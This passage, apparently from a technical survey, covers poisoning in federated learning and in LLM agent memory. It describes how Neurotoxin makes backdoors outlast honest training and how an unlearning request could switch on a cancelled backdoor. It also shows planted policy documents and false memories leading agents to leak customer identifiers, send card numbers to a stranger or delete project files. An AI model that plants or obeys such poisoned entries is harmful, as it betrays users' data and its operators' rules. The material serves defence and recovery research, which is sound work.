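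A compromised agent can sign a false record with its own valid key, so the method assumes that most contributing agents are honest. The server screens for false records by comparing outcomes and looking for outliers among the records' vectors, two ideas familiar from federated learning. Li and colleagues report that this screening was 92.8% accurate on a test set in which 10% of the records were false, so accepting every record would have been 90% accurate. On the programming tasks, the screening was 89.4% accurate, slightly worse than accepting every record.

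## How long poison lasts and how it is removed

Some poison will get past any defence, so the harm it does also depends on how long it stays and how hard it is to remove. A federated backdoor usually fades once the attacker stops, but removing it takes a lot of work. A poisoned memory entry can stay permanently, although deleting it takes a single operation once somebody has found it.

### Why a federated backdoor fades

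A backdoor depends on certain parameters having particular values. After the attacker leaves, honest clients keep changing those parameters for their own tasks, even if none of their data contradict the backdoor. Suppose the backdoor depends on a parameter being 2.0, and each round of honest training moves it a tenth of the remaining distance towards 0. Half of the attacker's change is gone after seven rounds. If honest clients hardly use the parameter and each round moves it only a hundredth of the remaining distance, this takes 69 rounds.

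*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack based on this difference. A few parameters account for most of the length of a typical honest update. The attacker finds the parameters that changed most in the shared model during the previous round (the top 1%, for example) and trains its backdoor without changing them. Excluding too many parameters makes the backdoor hard to learn.

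*Neurotoxin: Durable Backdoors in Federated Learning* tested its attack on a next-word predictor with 8,000 clients, trying to make the predictor complete common phrases with insults. The attacker controlled one client per round for a limited number of rounds and then left, and the server clipped all updates. In one run, an ordinary backdoor worked less than half the time after 11 rounds and not at all after 24. With Neurotoxin, the backdoor worked more than half the time for 67 rounds and took more than 170 to disappear. The table shows how many rounds the backdoor kept working more than half the time in other runs.

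| Test | Rounds with the attacker | Ordinary backdoor | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-word trigger | 80 | 78 | 123 |
| Two-word trigger | 80 | 54 | 93 |
| One-word trigger | 80 | 32 | 122 |
| 100 clients per round instead of ten | 150 | 56 | 154 |
| No noise | 40 | 17 | 70 |
| Server adds noise | 40 | 13 | 41 |

Neurotoxin helped most with the one-word trigger. Honest clients often use common words, so they quickly overwrite an ordinary backdoor triggered by such a word. Noise shortened Neurotoxin's lifespan by about two fifths and the ordinary backdoor's by about a quarter, probably because noise also disturbs the parameters that honest clients leave alone. A server can also apply only the largest changes in each combined update, which discards much of the change Neurotoxin makes. Zhang and colleagues found that this weakened the attack but did not stop it.

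Google's Japanese keyboard model went through about 79 training rounds a day. At that pace, 67 rounds pass in less than a day, although each round had far more clients than the rounds in these tests. A backdoor planted halfway through training would therefore probably be gone before release. But backdoors fade only with further training, so any poison still in the model when training ends stays in the released version until the next one replaces it. Attacking late is therefore more effective here too, as it was with label flipping.

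### Repairing a trained model

Engineers who discover malicious clients after an attack could go back to an earlier version of the model. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *FedRecover* that the server may not know in which round the attack began. A backdoor causes no drop in accuracy that would reveal it. The server could return to the last version from before any of the detected clients took part, but no such version exists if one of them, such as a hospital, joined in round one.

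Training a new model without the malicious clients solves the problem, but every remaining client has to repeat all its work. FedRecover avoids most of this by estimating what those clients would send. During the original training, the server stores every shared model $\bar w_t$ and every client's update $\bar\Delta_t^i$. It then starts a new model without the malicious clients. If that model has reached $\hat w_t$ in round $t$, the estimate for client $i$ is

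$$\hat\Delta_t^i = \bar\Delta_t^i + H_t^i\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t) ,$$

where the matrix $H_t^i$ describes how the client's update changes as the parameters change.

With a single parameter, $H$ is a number. Suppose a client sent an update of 1.0 when the parameter was 4.0, and the server has calculated that the client's update falls by 0.2 for every unit the parameter rises. If the parameter is 6.0 in the same round of the recovery, the server estimates the update as $1.0 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.6$. In a neural network, $H$ is too large to store and changes during training, so the server approximates its effect from rounds in which it has real updates.

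Errors in the estimates can build up, so the server asks clients for real updates in the first $T_w$ rounds, in every $T_c$-th round after that, and in the last $T_f$ rounds. It also asks whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. Apart from these extra requests, each client computes about

$$T_w + T_f + \frac{T - T_w - T_f}{T_c}$$

updates in a training run of $T$ rounds. With 1,000 rounds, 20 at the start, five at the end and every twentieth in between, that is about 73 updates instead of 1,000.

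In one test on handwritten digits, 40 malicious clients planted a backdoor that always worked. Full retraining and FedRecover both cut the backdoor's success rate to 1% and produced a model with a 7% error rate, but FedRecover saved clients 88% of the work. Cao and colleagues prove that the recovered model stays close to the retrained one. The proof relies on assumptions that may not hold for neural networks, including that the server has found all the malicious clients. In their tests, recovery still worked when the detector missed some malicious clients or flagged honest ones.

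The method suits groups of organisations better than phones. The server has to store each client's updates separately, which secure aggregation prevents. For 100 clients, 1,000 rounds and a model with a million parameters at four bytes each, the stored updates take up 400 GB. A phone that takes part only once may also be unavailable when the server requests a real update.

Removing a client's influence from a model is a form of machine unlearning, which people also request for privacy reasons. One older approach trains several separate models, so engineers need to retrain only those that used the unwanted data. Cao and colleagues object that malicious clients may have contributed to many of the models. In the voting scheme with 1,000 clients and groups of ten, removing the influence of 20 malicious clients would mean retraining 18.4% of the models.

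An attacker could also use removal to activate a backdoor. Suppose it controls two clients, one of which plants a backdoor while the other sends updates that cancel it, so the finished model is clean. The second client then asks the operator to remove its contribution for privacy reasons. When the server redoes the training without that contribution, the backdoor appears. An operator therefore has to test a model again after removing a client's contribution.

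### Why memory entries persist

Most later sessions add entries to a memory without overwriting the old ones. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a system of three agents that write business reports and share a memory. The attacker uploaded one document, worded like a compliance policy, that led the agents to include customer numbers or other identifiers that the real rules prohibit. After each session, the system stored the agents' outputs in the same memory.

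The share of outputs that followed the real rules fell to 19.3% of its initial value within five sessions and was no higher after 20, although the attacker did nothing more. Ahad and colleagues tested only 14 of their most effective documents this way, so a typical document would do less damage. Harmless entries on the same subject can also keep a poisoned one from being retrieved, as they did in MemoryDojo.

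A poisoned procedure can become more trusted the longer it stays. Suppose the office assistant has learned a procedure for month-end reports that also sends a copy to a stranger. Each run produces a correct report without an error message, and the memory system counts it as a success. If a procedure has had $s$ successes in $n$ runs, a simple way to rank it is by

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2} .$$

After 20 runs, the poisoned procedure scores 21/22, or 0.95. A new, honest procedure with one successful run scores 0.67, so the agent keeps choosing the poisoned one and the honest one gets no more runs to raise its score. Even if the user reports the next run as harmful, the poisoned procedure's score falls only to 0.91. The score is based on finished reports and doesn't reflect who else received them.

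The false experiences that Srivastava and He planted carried the tag "validated" from the start, so they didn't need a record of successful runs. A federated backdoor weakens as honest clients keep training, but an honest user can strengthen a poisoned procedure by using it. One remedy is to suspend a procedure after one confirmed harm, however good its record. Another is to count a run as a success only if a separate check, such as comparing the recipients with an approved list, also passes.

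### Delayed effects and wrong diagnoses

*Hidden in Memory* describes false memories about a user that, like the dormant entries in the MemPoison benchmark, can have no effect at first and then reappear in several later conversations.

To study this delay, two researchers at the University of Calgary simulated 2,614 multi-step attacks on agents with memory. One of them describes the work in *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* (Homeland Security Newswire). The four types of attack were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Backdoor and slow-drift attacks in particular could look normal for most of an interaction, and tests that judged each step separately could miss them until the harm occurred.

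The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026) concludes that developers should test the memory write, the agent's answers and its later actions as one sequence. It also notes that simulated attacks can't show how common such attacks are in practice. A long delay makes repair harder because the agent has had more time to act on the poisoned entry and write new ones based on it, and recent backups will contain the poison too.

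When the harm finally appears, it can look like a fault in the language model. Ahad and colleagues give the example of a company whose board reports suddenly contain customer numbers. The company retrains the model and the problem seems to go away, but it returns in the next reporting cycle because a false policy is still in the agent's memory. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that an agent may explain its behaviour fluently without naming the memory behind it. The user then cannot tell which stored preference to correct.

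Ahad and colleagues prove that for any record of a poisoned agent's sessions, a misaligned model with a clean memory could have produced the same record. They conclude that an operator can't distinguish the two cases by examining the model. The theorem holds only if the record leaves out what the agent retrieved, and it doesn't rule out running the same task with the agent's memory and with an empty one. If the harm occurs only with the agent's memory, retraining the model is unlikely to be the right first response.

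The paper's own results also suggest that the cause is often visible. For 59 of 65 effective documents, the agent's written reasoning cited the false policy as its authority, so anyone who read the reasoning would have known where to look. One of the three automatic methods tested blamed the model in all 64 cases it examined. The paper's summary cites this result, but the other two methods gave less clear results. All three were designed for ordinary failures, and even on those their accuracy had reached only 53.5%.

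### Tracing an entry

Suppose the office assistant stored the stranger's false booking address on 1 June and used it on 22 June to book a table. By 1 July, when the bank reports a fraudulent charge, the poison has spread to several places. The table compares searching the assistant's memory for the address with following recorded provenance, here a log of the entries each session retrieved and wrote.

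| What the poison has affected | Search for the address | Recorded provenance |
|---|---|---|
| The original entry with the address | Found | Found |
| The record of the booking, with the address | Found | Found |
| A procedure: "Enter the card number on the restaurant's site before asking for a table" | Missed | Found |
| A monthly summary: "Restaurants now want card details in advance" | Missed | Found |
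| A copy of the address in a colleague's agent | Missed | Found if the agents log what they share |
| The card number sent on 22 June | Found only if the booking record mentions it | Found in the log of that session |

Without provenance, the operator can delete the two entries that contain the address, but the assistant will keep giving out card numbers too early. The operator can instead restore a backup from 31 May. That removes all the poison from the assistant's own memory, along with every legitimate entry from June, but it doesn't change the colleague's agent.

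With provenance, the operator can trace the effects step by step:

1. Start with the false entry and list the sessions that retrieved it.
2. List everything those sessions wrote, sent or shared with other agents.
3. Repeat both steps for each new entry until no more turn up.
4. Delete the false entries, rewrite the summary from its other sources, warn the colleague and cancel the card.

Cancelling the card prevents further charges, but changing the memory cannot take back a number the stranger already has. Copies in other agents are a bigger problem when many agents draw on one source. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a shared store, or a summariser that serves a whole fleet, can affect many agents at once.

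Tracing provenance tends to flag too many entries. If the assistant also noted on 22 June that a guest is allergic to nuts, that entry would be marked as suspect because the same session had retrieved the false address. An agent like Hermes loads its stored memory into every session, so everything written since 1 June would be suspect.

The record can also be wrong if a language model writes it. *Is it my preference?* (2026) tested three memory systems with 125 posts designed to make them attribute statements to the wrong person. The rate of wrong attributions was 75.7% for A-MEM, 78.1% for Mem0 and 99.0% for Hindsight. These errors occurred mainly because the systems misunderstood who was speaking, so asking the model to record its sources more carefully would not have helped much. This is another reason to leave the labelling to software outside the model, as Louck does.

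An operator can check whether a suspect entry causes the harm by removing it, rerunning the task and seeing whether the harm disappears. Ahad and colleagues report that a test based on such comparisons identified the responsible entry 87.5% of the time without false alarms. *DriftGuard* (2026) aims to estimate each retrieved entry's contribution while the agent is in use. Such comparisons are harder when the false information has been copied. If both the original entry and the booking record contain the false address, the agent still goes to the stranger's site after either one is removed. Both entries look harmless when tested separately, so the operator has to remove related entries together.

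### Repairing an entry when the agent retrieves it

*ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) repairs an agent's experiences, which are lessons it has drawn from past tasks, only when the agent is about to use them. In the paper's example, an agent draws a general lesson from a false note that routine cleanup means emptying the whole workspace. When a user later asks it to remove temporary files, it deletes project files as well.

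ExpGuard links each experience to the actions and files it came from. When the agent retrieves an experience, a trained predictor uses these links and the current task to estimate the risk that the experience will help an attacker and the risk that it will make the legitimate task fail. If either risk is too high, a language model rewrites the experience and the predictor checks the new version. ExpGuard withholds an experience that remains risky after a set number of rewrites.

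To train the predictor, Chen and colleagues ran the same task twice from the same starting point, once with the original experience and once with its instructions neutralised. If the attack succeeded only with the original, they labelled that experience as risky. This required many extra runs, but only during training.

ExpGuard reduced attack success by 26 to 59 percentage points in tests of three attacks on three sets of tasks. The table shows its best and worst results, in percent.

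| Attack and tasks | Attack success, no defence | With ExpGuard | Tasks completed, no defence | With ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False successes, MemoryArena | 67.9 | 8.8 | 21.8 | 67.8 |
| Dormant memories, AppWorld | 52.7 | 26.5 | 38.1 | 59.9 |

The defence added about ten seconds to each task on average. Rewriting an experience keeps the useful part, which deletion would lose. However, the predictor's risk threshold has to be above zero. At zero, no attack succeeded, but the system withheld every experience and agents completed only 11% to 13% of their tasks.

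These tests measure protection during later tasks, not recovery from earlier harm. Chen and colleagues don't measure whether ExpGuard finds every entry derived from a poisoned one, or whether anyone can undo the agent's earlier actions, for example by restoring the deleted project files. The comparison also includes no agents with a clean memory, so it doesn't show how much of the lost performance came back. ExpGuard checks an experience only when the agent explicitly retrieves it, so a system that places memory directly into every session would need a separate check.
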